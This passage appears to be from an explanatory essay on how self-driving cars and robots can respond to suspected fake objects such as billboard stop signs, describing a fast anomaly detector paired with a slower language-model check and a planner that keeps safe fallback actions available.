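Nassi's objection to cars that ignore unconfirmed objects also applies to any machine that ignores suspected pictures, because some of those will be real objects flagged by mistake. If 1 in 100 of the stop signs that a car detects is on a billboard, and the car checks them as accurately as GPT-4o did in Ronecker and colleagues' test, 96% of the signs it ignores as pictures will be real. Somebody could also make a real obstacle look like a picture so that the machine ignores it.

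Instead of ignoring the sign, the car can treat the alarm as a reason to check more carefully while keeping a safe response available. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) built such a system and tested it on drones and simulated cars. A fast program compares each observation with the machine's earlier experience. If it finds nothing similar, a slower language model assesses whether the anomaly is dangerous and which of several prepared responses to use.

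Meanwhile, the planner allows only movements that leave it possible both to continue as before and to switch to any of the safe responses. A drone flying to a landing pad, for example, must stay close enough to reach another landing site. The planner guarantees both options for a fixed number of time steps, chosen to cover the longest time the language model should need.

The fast program runs 20 times a second on a small onboard computer. Sinha and colleagues report that this is 357 times as fast as querying GPT-4 over the internet. That implies a GPT-4 answer takes about 18 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel 250 metres. Newer models may answer faster, but a slow check is easier to fit into a robot arm's work than into city driving.

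The fast program must also avoid raising too many false alarms. If it checks 20 observations a second and its threshold passes 95% of ordinary ones, it would raise an average of one false alarm per second, and the machine would spend most of its time in its cautious mode.

If the careful check gives no clear answer, the cost rule still applies, so the car should brake for the possible pedestrian, while the robot arm can ask the person who gave the instruction. A picture can still cause some trouble under this policy, because a car may slow down to examine a projected pedestrian.
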